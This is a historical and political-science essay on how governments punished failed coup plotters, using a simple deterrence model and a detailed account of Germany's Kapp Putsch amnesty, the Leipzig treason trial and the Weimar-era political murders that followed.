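# How democracies punished failed coup plotters and what followed

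## What a government must decide after a coup fails

A coup d'état is an illegal attempt by people who work inside the state, most often army officers, to seize control at the top. Nearly half of all attempts fail. The Cline Center's *Coup d'État Project*, a University of Illinois dataset, lists, for the period from 1945 to early 2026, 472 successful coups, 408 failed attempts and 281 conspiracies that never reached an attempt.

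Most leaders of failed coups survive them, and the government they tried to remove then has to decide what to do with them. It can prosecute only those who gave the orders, or also everyone who followed them. It can use the ordinary courts, a military court whose judges may have served with the accused, or a special court created for the occasion, which will work quickly but look rushed. It also has to set the penalties and, when someone eventually proposes releasing the prisoners, decide when to grant clemency and to whom. Germany faced these choices after the Kapp Putsch of 1920, France after the Algiers putsch of 1961, and Spain after the coup attempt of 23 February 1981. Brazil, South Korea and the United States have faced them in recent years.

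Governments around the world have responded to failed coups and alleged plots in very different ways, from executing plotters to demoting them. John Chin and Joe Wright, political scientists who keep a dataset of every coup attempt since the Second World War, describe this range in Talking Points Memo's *The Difference Between the Coup Plotters Who Are Held to Account* (2025). Mobutu Sese Seko, the dictator of Zaire, executed more than a dozen junior officers and civilians over an alleged plot in 1978. Other governments exile plotters, which discourages their supporters from mobilising, or only demote them. Chin and Wright cite an estimate that 40% of conspirators receive relatively light punishment. *How Jair Bolsonaro plotted to steal Brazil's 2022 election* (De Bruin and Sullivan, 2025) reports that slightly over 60% of conspirators in failed coups between 1950 and 2010 were imprisoned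 or executed, which looks like the other part of the same estimate. Both figures include dictatorships as well as democracies.

### What counts as a coup, and what counts as mercy

*Global instances of coups from 1950 to 2010*, by Powell and Thyne, defines a coup attempt as an illegal, overt attempt by soldiers or other people within the state to remove the sitting executive. Many researchers use this definition. "Illegal" excludes cases like that of the Thai general who bluntly advised his prime minister to step down in 2008. "Overt" excludes plots and rumours, partly because governments sometimes invent them to justify repression. "Within the state" excludes rebels and foreign armies, such as the Tanzanian forces that drove Idi Amin out of Uganda in 1979, but it includes civilians like Mamadou Dia, the Senegalese prime minister whose attempt in 1962 failed because it lacked support across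 the army. An attempt counts even if nobody dies. It succeeds if the plotters hold power for at least seven days, a cut-off that Powell and Thyne admit is somewhat arbitrary. The Soviet plotters who deposed Mikhail Gorbachev in 1991 therefore failed, because they removed him for only three days.

In a self-coup, a leader already in office acts illegally to keep or extend power. *The Trump Self-Coup Attempt* (Pion-Berlin, Bruneau and Goetze, 2022) adds that the leader coerces another branch of government, or threatens to. This separates a self-coup from the slower and often legal erosion of checks on a president. The paper counts 31 self-coups since the mid-twentieth century. Only two of the seven that began in presidential democracies succeeded, and the outcome depended on whether the military backed the leader.

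Powell and Thyne exclude self-coups from their data, and self-coups also differ greatly from ordinary coups in how they are punished. The executive prosecutes the plotters after an ordinary coup fails, but a leader who attempts a self-coup must first be removed from office. This is why the most common fate of such leaders in democracies, as Chin and Wright report, is impeachment and removal. Self-coups are also becoming more frequent. In an article on South Korea's martial law crisis of December 2024, Asia Times reported that a third of all self-coup attempts by elected leaders since 1946 had occurred in the past decade.

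Mercy has two main legal forms, amnesty and pardon. An amnesty is a law that ends prosecution or punishment for a whole class of offences or people. If it takes effect before any trial, no court rules on what happened. A pardon is an act of the executive that cancels or shortens the sentences of named people, or of a defined group, after conviction.

A purge removes disloyal or suspected people from office or command, with or without trial, so a government can purge an army while prosecuting almost nobody. Democratic consolidation is the point at which no significant group tries to take power except through elections. It is hard to date because an army that isn't attempting a coup may be loyal or may be waiting for a better opportunity.

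### How punishment can affect the next attempt

Deterrence is the effect of expected punishment on people who have not yet acted. Criminologists have studied it mostly in ordinary crime, and their main finding weakens the case for exemplary sentences. *Five Things About Deterrence* (2016), from the US National Institute of Justice (NIJ), ranks the certainty of being caught far above the punishment itself as a deterrent. The criminologist Daniel Nagin, in *Deterrence*, states more exactly that certainty of apprehension deters better than the severity of the consequences that follow. This finding fits coups badly, because a general who has put tanks on the street and lost cannot hope to stay unidentified, as a burglar can. He does not know whether the government will dare to try him, whether the judges will convict him, or whether a later parliament will release him. The research on ordinary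 crime is a reason to look at the odds of punishment before the length of sentences, but it does not settle which matters more in deterring coups.

Incapacitation means taking away a plotter's means to try again, such as liberty, command, weapons or access, and it works whether or not anyone else sees it. De Bruin and Sullivan distinguish coercive capital, the weapons and troops that an officer loses on dismissal, from social capital, the ability to rally the public, which a popular politician usually keeps after leaving office. Dismissal may therefore incapacitate a colonel but have little effect on a former president. Some soldiers replace their lost coercive capital with social capital. Hugo Chávez, for example, went to prison for leading a failed coup in Venezuela in 1992 and won the presidential election in 1998.

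A trial can also make the facts public. Testimony and documents make it harder to claim that there was no coup or that the leaders knew nothing of it. In Brazil, the police set out some of the evidence before any trial. They stated in an 884-page report in late 2024 that former president Jair Bolsonaro, who had denied knowing of any plot, had presented the commanders of the armed forces with a draft decree to overturn the election. Public evidence matters more for coups than for most crimes because governments sometimes fabricate coup plots, which gives citizens reason to be suspicious. But a trial also gives defendants a platform, and a sympathetic judge can let them use it.

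Backlash is new violence, or sympathy for the plotters, that the punishment provokes. Evidence for it comes from counter-terrorism. *Impact of British Counterterrorist Strategies on Political Violence in Northern Ireland* (LaFree, Dugan and Korte, 2009) examined six British measures for both deterrence and backlash. According to a summary by the Crime and Justice Research Alliance, three seemed to increase the risk of terrorism and two seemed to have no effect. Operation Motorman, a surge of more than 30,000 troops, was the only one associated with a lower risk. Irish republicans had a population to recruit from, which a handful of disgraced generals may lack. Backlash is therefore a serious worry after a coup trial mainly where the plotters fought for a cause that many others share.

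### A simple model of deterrence

Economists treat the decision to join a coup as a gamble. Zablotsky (1992), in *A Public Choice Approach to Military Coups d'Etat*, follows the economist Gordon Tullock in having each officer weigh the payoffs if the coup succeeds against the penalties if it fails. Gassebner, Gutmann and Voigt (2016), in *When to Expect a Coup D’État?*, build a similar calculation on Gary Becker's economics of crime. In its barest form it needs four quantities. Let p be the chance of success as the plotter sees it, V the value of power, s the chance of being punished after failure, and C the cost of that punishment. The plotter acts if

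pV > (1 − p)sC

The left side is the expected gain and the right side the expected loss. Solving for p gives the lowest chance of success at which the gamble is worth taking:

p* = sC / (V + sC)

Baker, Eltokhy and Guo (2026) reach the same threshold in *Empirical Global Games of Regime Change*, with a single term k in place of sC. The numbers below are illustrative, because nobody can measure the value of power and the harm of prison on the same scale.

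| Value of power (V) | Cost of punishment (C) | Chance of punishment (s) | Threshold (p*) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 10 | 1 | 0.50 |
| 10 | 10 | 0.6 | 0.38 |
| 10 | 10 | 0.1 | 0.09 |
| 10 | 100 | 0.1 | 0.50 |
| 100 | 10 | 1 | 0.09 |

With V and C both at 10, certain punishment deters every plotter who puts the chance of success below 0.5. If the chance of punishment, s, is only 0.1, that threshold falls to about 0.09, so a coup with a one-in-ten chance of success becomes worth trying. Raising s deters most when s is low. An increase from 0 to 0.1 lifts the threshold by 0.09, while an increase from 0.9 to 1 lifts it by less than 0.03.

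The fourth row shows a weakness in the model. Only the product sC enters the formula, so a penalty ten times as harsh makes up for a chance of punishment ten times smaller. A government that took this literally would hand out rare but very harsh sentences, the policy that research on ordinary crime gives least reason to trust. The last row shows that when the prize is large enough, even certain punishment stops only the attempts that were nearly hopeless anyway.

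The formula also sets the value of doing nothing at zero, but Gassebner and colleagues compare the gamble with the plotter's position under the status quo, which can be bad. Suppose an officer expects to lose his post in the next purge, a loss of 5 on the same scale. With V and C at 10 and punishment certain, the chance of success he needs to justify a coup attempt drops from 0.5 to 0.25. A government that purges officers on mere suspicion can therefore provoke a coup.

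p is not fixed either, since it depends on how many others join. In the model of Baker and colleagues, a coup succeeds if the share of potential participants who join reaches the strength of the regime, which each of them observes with a small error. As that error shrinks towards zero, everyone joins if the regime's strength is below V/(V + k), and nobody joins if it is above. If sC replaces k and the other numbers stay the same, certain punishment protects any regime that only more than half of the potential participants could bring down. With s at 0.1, punishment protects only a regime that it would take more than 91% of them to bring down. Weak punishment makes each officer more willing to act and a coup more likely to succeed, because each knows that the others face the same small risk.

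### The price of a quick surrender

While a coup is still going on, however, the prospect of punishment gives rebels a reason to keep fighting. Suppose rebels hold a parliament building and their chance of success has fallen to one in ten. If surrender brings the same certain punishment as defeat, they lose nothing by holding out. If the value of winning (V) and the harm from punishment (C) are both 10, fighting on is worth 0.1 × 10 − 0.9 × 10, or −8, while surrender is worth −10. If the government promises immunity, surrender is worth 0, so the rebels put down their weapons. This saves lives and possibly the government.

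The bargain puts future governments at greater risk because officers who watch it learn that they can negotiate after a failed coup. If they come to expect that half of all failed attempts will end in immunity, s falls from 1 to 0.5 and their threshold for attempting a coup falls from 0.5 to 0.33. Germany faced this problem in 1920 and Spain in 1981, when surrender bargains helped end the coups.

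A government can break its word and punish the rebels once they have disarmed, but the next rebels will not believe its offers. A better option is to offer leniency to those who followed orders but not to those who gave them. In Zablotsky's model, an officer who helps to put down a coup is rewarded if it fails, and one who supports it faces a heavier penalty the deeper his involvement, so followers have good reason to change sides early. As they do, the leaders have less to bargain with. The government therefore begins deciding whom to prosecute during the coup itself, through what its negotiators offer and to whom.

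Chin and Wright are more optimistic about punishment. They point out that failed plotters, unlike leaders still in office, "do not have to be coaxed out of power", so holding them to account should deter others without giving anyone a reason to fight on. This is right once the plotters are in custody, but not on the night of the coup, and a president whose self-coup has failed may still hold office the next day.

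### What three countries can and cannot prove

Germany, France and Spain treated their plotters differently and had different futures, but three cases are too few to show that the treatment explains the futures. Gassebner and colleagues found about a hundred proposed causes of coups in earlier research. They tested 66 of them in more than three million regressions, using monthly data from 164 countries between 1952 and 2011, and identified slow economic growth, earlier coups and other political violence as particularly conducive to new attempts. With only three countries and dozens of candidate causes, many other explanations will fit as well as punishment does.

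Governments do not choose leniency at random, either. A weak government may pardon its officers because it fears them, and the same weakness may invite the next coup. Leniency and new coups would then appear together even if leniency had no effect. Successful deterrence is also very hard to observe, since a general who considers a coup and decides against it seldom leaves a record. Baker and colleagues note that coups may become rarer because regimes are stronger, rebellion offers smaller rewards, or plotters' knowledge and coordination have changed. Larger samples help only in part. Easton and Siverson (2018), in *Leader survival and purges after a failed coup d’état*, found that harsher purges were associated with longer rule for autocrats but not for democratic leaders.

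Case histories can still narrow the possibilities. The order of events rules out some explanations, because a court's sentence cannot have provoked violence that began before anyone expected it. Changes within one country are more informative than contrasts between countries, because when courts turn from lenient to strict within a few years, much of the army, the constitution and the public stays the same. Individual careers are the most direct evidence. Jerry Rawlings led a failed coup in Ghana in May 1979, seized power in another that June, and did so again in 1981, so whatever the state did to him after the first attempt did not frighten or disarm him for long. The case of a plotter who never tries again is weaker evidence, since he may have been afraid of prison or may have had no troops left to command.

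## Germany 1920–1921: a partial amnesty and a single conviction

Germany became a republic in November 1918, as it lost the First World War, but most of its generals, judges and senior officials had served the emperor. The Treaty of Versailles required it to cut its army, the Reichswehr, to 100,000 men and disband the Freikorps, volunteer units that the government had used against left-wing risings. In March 1920 General Walther von Lüttwitz, who commanded the troops around Berlin, protested against disbanding one of these units, Captain Hermann Ehrhardt's naval brigade, and lost his post. On 13 March Ehrhardt's men marched into Berlin, and Wolfgang Kapp, the head of a farm-credit institution in East Prussia, declared himself chancellor. General Hans von Seeckt had told the defence minister that troops do not fire on troops, so President Friedrich Ebert and most of the cabinet fled. But workers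 across the country joined a general strike, senior civil servants refused to obey Kapp, and the central bank would not give him money. He and Lüttwitz gave up on 17 March.

Right-wing politicians made it easier for the putschists to give up. Körner's *Der Prozess gegen die Kapp-Putschisten vor dem Reichsgericht* describes how representatives of the German National People's Party and the more moderate German People's Party promised to work for early elections and an amnesty. They could not bind the government, but Eugen Schiffer, the vice-chancellor and minister of justice, was negotiating too. The Rosa-Luxemburg-Stiftung, a left-wing foundation, notes that he had stayed in Berlin as the cabinet's authorised representative. The Bayerische Staatsbibliothek's *Unruhen, Gewalttätigkeiten in Deutschland*, an index entry for debates in the Reichstag, the German parliament, lists later speeches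 about his amnesty talks with party leaders and with Lüttwitz. Schiffer accepted Lüttwitz's resignation in Ebert's name, left him his full pension rights and suggested that he go abroad until parliament had decided on an amnesty.

The bargain probably shortened the coup by a few days at most. The strike had already made it impossible for Kapp to govern, and Lüttwitz's own commanders were deserting him. By then the negotiators were more afraid of revolution than of Kapp. In the Ruhr, Germany's main industrial region, armed workers were fighting the army, and some of them wanted a communist republic. The Berlin police did nothing to stop the coup's leaders from escaping. Kapp fled to Sweden, Lüttwitz to Hungary and Ehrhardt to Bavaria, where a right-wing government had just taken office.

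### Whom the amnesty covered

The cabinet at first demanded penalties for everyone who took part in the coup. On the day the brigade entered Berlin, Chancellor Gustav Bauer filed a complaint of high treason against Kapp, Lüttwitz, Ehrhardt and others. But the three governing parties lost their joint majority in the elections of June 1920, and the decision on punishment passed to a more conservative Reichstag.

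The law of 4 August 1920 granted amnesty to people who had committed offences while resisting a treasonable attack on the Reich, the national state. It also covered people who had taken part in such an attack, unless they were its "authors and leaders" (*Urheber und Führer*). Common crimes remained punishable. One of the bill's four sponsors was Schiffer, who had negotiated with Lüttwitz in March.

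The Reichstag voted down a blanket amnesty for the putschists, although writers often describe this law as one. The Bayerische Staatsbibliothek's index entry *Amnestie* lists two rival bills that would have covered all political offences against the Reich, one from Georg Ledebour on the far left and the other from Oskar Hergt, the leader of the German National People's Party. The majority rejected both, so the leaders of the putsch could still face trial for high treason.

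However, the Reichstag did not define "author" or "leader", so a general who put his garrison at Kapp's disposal might count as a leader locally but a follower nationally. Paul von Lettow-Vorbeck, the army commander in Schwerin, placed himself under Lüttwitz's orders, and his troops fired on workers who had occupied the post office. The authorities dropped the case against him. The Bundesarchiv's *BArch R 3001/5037*, a Justice Ministry file covering March 1920 to September 1921, lists eleven people under the heading of high treason. One of them, the former pastor Gottfried Traub, whom Kapp had chosen for a Prussian ministry, received an amnesty.

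Emil Julius Gumbel, a statistician and pacifist who documented the period's political violence, published the overall results in a 1922 book (available on Project Gutenberg). Gumbel fiercely opposed the nationalist right, but his figures came from the minister of justice. Of 705 cases, 412 ended in amnesty, the authorities discontinued 176, and 109 lapsed because of death or for other reasons. Seven were still open, and one had ended in punishment. Gumbel dates these figures to May 1921, seven months before the only conviction he knew of, so either the date is wrong or he overlooked somebody.

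Gumbel blamed the courts more than the law. He wrote that they refused to count even most of the generals and ministers who had backed Kapp as leaders, but treated minor party officials as leaders of the workers' unrest and so could convict them despite the amnesty. The Reichsgericht, the supreme court in Leipzig, recognised only nine leaders of the putsch. Gumbel mocked the idea that nine men could have ruled almost a whole empire by themselves.

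### The trial in Leipzig

The Reichsgericht tried three men between 7 and 21 December 1921. Traugott von Jagow, a former Berlin police chief, had been Kapp's Prussian minister of the interior. Georg Wilhelm Schiele, a doctor, had advised Kapp on the economy. Konrad von Wangenheim, a former chairman of the Farmers' League, was to have been minister of agriculture.

Kapp, Lüttwitz and Ehrhardt were out of reach, as were Colonel Max Bauer and Captain Waldemar Pabst, who had managed the National Union, the political circle behind the plot. The prosecutors separated these men's cases from the rest and charged only three people who had been visibly active in the government quarter and were still in Berlin. According to Körner, they did this to avoid a giant trial and because they shared the government's aim of calming the country.

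Erich Ludendorff, the most famous suspect, appeared at the trial in Leipzig as a witness. He had effectively run Germany's war effort from 1916 and had founded the National Union with Kapp in 1919. He was standing at the Brandenburg Gate when the brigade arrived, and later claimed to have been out for a walk. Gumbel lists him as present at every meeting of Kapp's cabinet. But the prosecutors had investigated only what happened in the government quarter, not the National Union, and the defence lawyers did not ask about it either. Conservative witnesses put all the blame on Kapp and Lüttwitz, who were absent from the trial.

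A Reuters report in the Thames Star, *A Fiasco* (1921), described the hearing as a "skinsaving competition" and said Ludendorff's evidence revealed hopeless muddle among the plotters. That picture suited the accused, because it was hard to call them leaders if they had merely been swept along by events. Körner judged that the hearing produced nothing the investigators did not already know.

The defence lawyers' boldest argument was that the treason law, paragraph 81 of the imperial-era criminal code, protected only the constitution of 1871, which the revolution had abolished. If they were right, nobody could commit treason against the republic until parliament passed a new law. The judges answered that a successful revolution puts the state on a new foundation, and that the existing law then protects the new state automatically. Constitutional scholars unanimously agreed, and Körner thinks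 any other ruling would have caused a scandal.

The lawyers also pleaded self-defence on behalf of the new constitution, arguing that the accused had only wanted the elections to which Germans were entitled. The plea had some basis in fact. The National Assembly, elected in January 1919 to write the constitution, had finished that work in August but continued to sit as a parliament, and it had chosen Ebert as president although the constitution provided for a popular vote. The judges replied that wanting elections does not justify a military putsch and that under German law the end does not justify the means.

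Jagow undermined this defence himself. He claimed "the right of 9 November 1918", the day of the revolution, and told the court that it could shoot him but could not convict him under a paragraph of the law. Kapp wrote from Sweden in the *Berliner Tageblatt* that he had wanted to get rid of journalists and trade unionists who had set up what he called a Jewish regime. His article is hard to reconcile with a campaign for constitutional elections, but the court ignored it.

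Only the argument about the amnesty succeeded. Schiele and Wangenheim had said they were willing to take office but had not taken it, and the judges agreed that they had played subordinate parts. The court discontinued their cases because the amnesty covered them, without finding them innocent, though the Thames Star reported an acquittal. Jagow argued that he had known nothing of the plan and had joined only after the overthrow, but he had taken office and issued orders, and the court convicted him of high treason.

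Jagow received five years of fortress detention (*Festungshaft*), an honourable and comfortable form of custody for offenders whom a court judged to have acted on principle. The judges chose this minimum sentence because he had acted from patriotic motives. Almost everyone who attempts a coup claims to be saving the country, so the same reasoning could apply to nearly all of them. In 1924 a Munich court gave Adolf Hitler the same minimum for the same offence, as *Anmerkungen zum Hitler-Prozess (1924)* notes.

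Körner says the trial was closer to a farce and contrasts the sentence with the 3,000 lives that, by his figures, the putsch cost. He suspects that the judges convicted Jagow mainly because they needed someone to apply their ruling on treason to. On that reading, the only man the court punished had no part in planning the coup. Ludwig Ebermayer, the chief prosecutor, blamed the Reichstag for leaving "authors" and "leaders" undefined, and thought that repeated amnesties had made the criminal law less of a deterrent.

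Historians disagree on whether Jagow served any of his sentence. Körner writes that he never had to begin it, officially for health reasons, and later received an amnesty. German History in Documents and Images, an online collection of sources, says he left prison after a few years. Neither cites a court or prison record, and both get names wrong. Körner gives the wrong first name for Colonel Bauer, and the online collection misspells Jagow's name. In 1922 Gumbel catalogued the favours the state had shown to Kapp, Lüttwitz and Ehrhardt, but he did not say that Jagow, the one man convicted, was at liberty. He would have had every reason to mention it, so the omission is a small piece of evidence that Jagow did go to prison.

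### What became of the leaders

Kapp came back in 1922 and gave himself up. Körner attributes this to wounded pride, because the trial had made his coup look amateurish. Gumbel's explanation is that Kapp expected little or no punishment after seeing Jagow's case. The authorities soon released him from custody for an operation, and he died of cancer that June, before prosecutors had charged him. The state had supposedly confiscated his property, but it let his son run the family estate.

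Lüttwitz was claiming a pension from the government by February 1922, while still abroad. According to Körner, he returned to Germany after two years and nobody troubled him. He then sued for his pension and won, as did Jagow.

The navy dismissed Ehrhardt with a full pension, and the authorities issued a warrant for him only later. Kapp had promised Ehrhardt's men extra daily pay and a bonus for bringing down Ebert's government. Gumbel reports that Ebert's government paid the bonus after the putsch. Meanwhile, Ehrhardt was living in Bavaria, where he could negotiate with Munich's police chief about finding places for groups of his men. He formed the remains of his brigade into Organisation Consul, a secret society that turned to assassination.

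Pabst went to Austria, where he organised right-wing militias, and Bauer eventually went to China. For these men, the exclusion of leaders from the amnesty meant years of exile, which was a real penalty. The Reichstag was still debating whether to amnesty the remaining Kapp leaders in 1924, according to the Bayerische Staatsbibliothek's index for that year, and the Bundesarchiv's *Kapp-Putsch-Amnestierung*, a file on the same subject from Bauer's papers, covers 1924 to 1927. Exile also cut Lüttwitz off from the troops he had commanded. Exclusion from the amnesty did much less to incapacitate Ehrhardt, who was hiding among friends inside Germany and still had followers.

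### Officers and officials

An official committee examined the conduct of 775 officers during the putsch. Gumbel reproduces its results:

| Outcome | Navy | Army | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Proceedings discontinued | 119 | 367 | 486 |
| Sent on leave | 40 | 51 | 91 |
| Transferred | 37 | 20 | 57 |
| Removed from post | 18 | 30 | 48 |
| Disciplinary penalty | 12 | 1 | 13 |
| Discharged | 4 | 2 | 6 |
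| No decision yet | 5 | 69 | 74 |
| All officers | 235 | 540 | 775 |

Gumbel's table shows that 54 officers lost their posts or left the service, so his statement that Kapp's supporters in the higher ranks of the army and the civil service kept their positions is too sweeping. But those 54 were only 7% of those the committee examined. The army then had to cut thousands of officers anyway to meet the peace treaty's limits, and the government could have used those cuts to purge it.

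Walther Reinhardt, the head of the army, had been one of the few senior officers willing to fight the putschists. He resigned in protest when the trade unions forced out the defence minister, Gustav Noske. Seeckt, who had refused to fight the putschists, succeeded Reinhardt. An ambitious officer could conclude that waiting to see who won was safer than defending the government.

### How the courts treated the left

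The Munich council republic of April 1919 is the closest comparison. Revolutionaries took over Bavaria's government, and troops crushed them in early May. To try them, Bavaria created special "people's courts" that worked quickly and allowed no appeals or retrials. A Bavarian representative told a Reichstag committee that courts had convicted 2,209 people for their part in the movement. Of these, 65 went to a penitentiary, 1,737 to ordinary prison and 407 to fortress detention. No special court tried the participants in the Kapp putsch. Gumbel complained that the Reichsgericht worked so slowly that most of them were not yet under investigation when the amnesty came.

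Gumbel also added up the sentences on each side. The 19 members and staff of Kapp's government received five years in total, all of it Jagow's sentence. The 52 people he listed for the council government received more than 135 years. One of them, a secretary in the war ministry, was sentenced to a year and three months, while Ludendorff was not charged. Gumbel attributed far more unlawful killings to Kapp's side than to the council republic, so greater violence by the left does not explain the gap.

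Courts also sentenced left-wing revolutionaries to fortress detention. The playwright Ernst Toller, who commanded revolutionary troops near Munich, received five years, the same sentence as Jagow. The courts' treatment of left and right differed much more in how many people they convicted and how far down the ranks they went.

The amnesty applied only to attacks on the Reich. Lawyers classed the Munich council republic as an attack on Bavaria alone, although the revolutionaries had broken off relations with the Reich. Kapp's followers therefore went free, while the Munich prisoners stayed in prison.

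In the Ruhr, workers had taken up arms against the putsch, and many went on fighting after it collapsed. On 19 March 1920, two days after Kapp gave up, Ebert decreed extraordinary courts martial to deal with the left-wing unrest rather than the putschists who had set it off. An agreement negotiated at Bielefeld on 24 March promised the Ruhr workers an amnesty. Courts convicted many of them anyway, and members of the Reichstag protested that the state had broken its word. The Social Democrat Hermann Müller wanted the amnesty law to follow the Bielefeld agreement, but the Reichstag passed a different bill. The officers had also heard promises of amnesty in the same fortnight, and the result favoured them much more than the workers.

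### Why the government was so lenient

The government had no army besides the Reichswehr and Freikorps, which crushed the Ruhr rising in early April 1920 and killed more than 1,000 workers, many of them without trial. Units that had supported the putsch a few weeks earlier, such as the Loewenfeld naval brigade, did some of the killing. Ebert could hardly arrest their officers when he needed them to fight. The centre-right parties in Berlin had already decided, while Kapp was still in the chancellery, that communism was now the main danger and that they had to win the officer corps back.

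This explains the spring of 1920 better than it explains what followed. The fighting in the Ruhr ended four months before the Reichstag passed the amnesty and twenty months before the judges sentenced Jagow. Communists rose again in central Germany in March 1921, which kept the fear of revolution alive, but by then there were other causes of leniency. The parties that had demanded wide prosecution no longer had a majority, and judges trained under the emperor were deciding who counted as a leader. Körner also suspects that having a brother who was a serving general helped Jagow.

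A government that needs its army for a month can suspend or transfer officers and postpone their trials until the emergency is over. The Reichstag's amnesty ruled out later trials for most of the officers who had deserted the republic, so the government could not prosecute them once the republic was secure enough to confront them.

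## Germany 1921–1933: political murder, the Hitler trial and the end of the republic

Organisation Consul (O.C.), the secret society that Captain Ehrhardt formed from his naval brigade after the Kapp Putsch, took its name from his alias, Consul Eichmann, according to German History in Documents and Images' *The Accused in the Rathenau Trial (October 13, 1922)*. Fiedler (2023), in *Erzberger, Rathenau, Scheidemann*, reports estimates of its strength in the autumn of 1921 ranging from 5,000 to 25,000 men. Only a small core carried out assassinations. The leaders usually chose the killers by lot, supplied money and weapons, and helped them escape. The society's statutes threatened informers with death.

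Kapp's failure had persuaded the extreme right that further coups were futile while the army stayed neutral, according to Weimarer Republik e.V.'s *The Weimar Republic*. Some in O.C. therefore worked out a different plan, which historians call the provocation strategy. Assassins would kill leading politicians to provoke workers into an armed rising and a general strike like the one that had defeated Kapp. With the strike as a pretext, O.C. hoped to help crush the rising and set up a military dictatorship. The courts' leniency helps to explain why the plotters were free to commit murder, but not why they turned to it, since they would have had the same reason to change their methods if the courts had been strict.

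### Three attacks in ten months

Matthias Erzberger, a former finance minister, had signed the armistice of November 1918. On 26 August 1921 two members of O.C., Heinrich Tillessen and Heinrich Schulz, shot him dead while he was walking in the Black Forest. The Bavarian police alerted the suspects with a written summons, gave them passports and escorted them to the Hungarian border. Munich's police chief, Ernst Pöhner, obtained the passports himself. Prosecutors charged only Manfred von Killinger, one of O.C.'s leaders, with aiding the murder, and a court in Offenburg acquitted him. It became certain only after 1945 that he had given the order. German courts then sentenced Tillessen to 15 years and Schulz to 12.

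*Gegen die Auswüchse der Demokratie* (2023) recounts that Tillessen told his interrogators he had been constantly bitter about Germany's disunity and powerlessness in the months before the murder. A man in that state is hard to deter, but Tillessen also had an obvious reason to describe himself that way to people investigating him for murder.

On 4 June 1922 two other members, Hans Hustert and Karl Oehlschläger, ambushed Philipp Scheidemann, the Social Democrat who had proclaimed the republic in 1918. One of them sprayed prussic acid in his face while the other stood by with a gun. A strong wind kept the fumes out of his lungs, and Scheidemann fired two shots before he fainted. On 24 June three men overtook the open car of Walther Rathenau, the foreign minister, whom the nationalist right hated because he was Jewish and because of his policy towards the wartime Allies. Ernst Werner Techow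 drove while Erwin Kern fired a submachine gun and Hermann Fischer threw a hand grenade. Rathenau died at once.

O.C. was linked to the Kapp Putsch most strongly through its leaders, Ehrhardt and the officers who had kept his brigade together. An assassin's membership of O.C. does not prove that he had marched on Berlin. Ehrhardt could not easily have organised thousands of men from prison, but the Bavarian government was sheltering him, so a stricter amnesty law would have changed nothing.

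### Gumbel's count

In *Vier Jahre Politischer Mord*, Gumbel (1922) counted political murders in Germany from 9 November 1918 to Rathenau's death. He defined a political murder as the premeditated, illegal killing of a named German by another German for domestic political reasons, committed as an individual act and not by a crowd.

| | Committed by the right | Committed by the left |
|---|---|---|
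| Murders | 354 | 22 |
| Murders wholly unpunished | 326 | 4 |
| Convictions | 24 | 38 |
| Confessed killers acquitted | 23 | 0 |
| Executions | 0 | 10 |
| Life sentences | 1 | 3 |
| Other imprisonment, in total | 90 years 2 months | 248 years 9 months |

Gumbel worked from court files, judgments, witness statements, and letters from lawyers and the families of the dead. For reports of trials he relied mainly on right-wing newspapers, so that nobody could accuse him of using friendly ones. He dropped cases in which the killers claimed that a crowd had attacked them, whether or not they could prove it, and he admitted applying his rules more strictly to killings by the right. He therefore probably understated the gap. The minister of justice confirmed his findings more than once, but Gumbel complained that the authorities had not punished any of the murderers he had named in his earlier pamphlet.

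He calculated an average punishment of 15 years per murder for the left and four months for the right. His totals give only about 11 years for the left and three months for the right, but both of his averages are correct if he counted a life sentence as roughly 30 years. The trial of Rathenau's killers accounted for more than 42 of the 90 years imposed on the right. The average for the other 353 murders was less than two months, not counting the one life sentence.

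The figures are less useful for judging the Kapp amnesty. Many of the dead were prisoners shot by government troops suppressing left-wing risings, above all in Munich in May 1919. By Gumbel's numbering, about 330 of the 354 killings came before the Reichstag passed the amnesty in August 1920, so the amnesty cannot have caused them. The figures do show that officers could already expect to escape punishment, since hundreds of killings had gone unpunished before the amnesty.

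Gumbel also said that his list was incomplete and that he had found it hardest to establish how far each investigation had got. Some cases he recorded as dormant may have been active.

### A law and a court to protect the republic

Chancellor Joseph Wirth told the Reichstag the day after Rathenau's murder that the enemy stood on the right. On 21 July 1922 parliament passed the Law for the Protection of the Republic, which used almost the same words as an earlier emergency decree, as German History in Documents and Images' *Verordnung zum Schutze der Republik (1922)* notes.

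The law made it a crime, in some cases punishable by death, to prepare or support the murder of members of the government. It punished people who joined a secret or subversive association that aimed to undermine the republic or held weapons illegally, and people who insulted the republic, its flag or its representatives. Officials gained wider powers to ban newspapers, meetings and associations. Courts had to order the deportation of convicted foreigners.

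The law also created a special court in Leipzig, the State Court for the Protection of the Republic (*Staatsgerichtshof*). The president appointed all nine members, so the existing judges had no say in the selection. Only three members came from the Reichsgericht, the ordinary supreme court. The other six did not need to be lawyers, and the government wanted convinced republicans in those seats. The court could try high treason and political murder, including crimes committed before July 1922, such as the attacks on Rathenau and Scheidemann.

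This was a serious attempt to correct the bias that had helped Jagow and his co-defendants in 1921, but the government changed only the judges. Ludwig Ebermayer, who had prosecuted Jagow, remained chief prosecutor and decided what the new judges would hear.

The State Court for the Protection of the Republic began well. According to Fiedler's *Das Reichsgerichtsgebäude und der Staatsgerichtshof zum Schutze der Republik* (2023), it upheld bans on many right-wing associations and newspapers, and on the Nazi Party in the autumn of 1923. In its first two murder trials, it imposed fairly heavy sentences and publicly defended the politicians the assassins had attacked.

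Thirteen people stood trial for Rathenau's murder in October 1922. During the manhunt, Kern had died in a gunfight with police and Fischer had killed himself. Techow received 15 years in a penitentiary. Ebermayer had wanted to open the case with a statement clearing O.C., but Gustav Radbruch, the minister of justice, stopped him. Ebermayer then left the organisation out of the indictment. One defendant confessed at length before the trial, and somebody sent him poisoned chocolates. The judges disbelieved the chief witness against O.C., a man who had infiltrated it and tried to warn both Scheidemann and Rathenau. They attributed the murder to the antisemitism of a few fanatics, although one of the accused had explained the provocation strategy to them in open court. The historian Martin Sabrow, whom Fiedler quotes, argues that accepting this motive would have forced the judges to ask which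 group the killers were serving.

Scheidemann's attackers went on trial that December. One of them was said to have told a friend that he had been chosen by lot, and the two men had far more money than they could explain. Ebermayer nevertheless advised the minister not to pursue the deeper background, because a quick conviction would help the reputation of the courts. Both men were sentenced to about ten years.

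The trial of O.C. itself did not open until October 1924. Local prosecutors in Offenburg had finished an indictment in the summer of 1922, but Ebermayer's office took over the case and held it for two years. Of the 74 original suspects, 26 minor figures stood trial, and only for belonging to a secret society. The prosecutor called their hatred of the republic understandable and asked the judges to acquit 16 of them. The court convicted 18 and sentenced them to between three and eight months. Ebermayer helped them avoid starting their sentences before an amnesty cancelled the punishments in December 1925.

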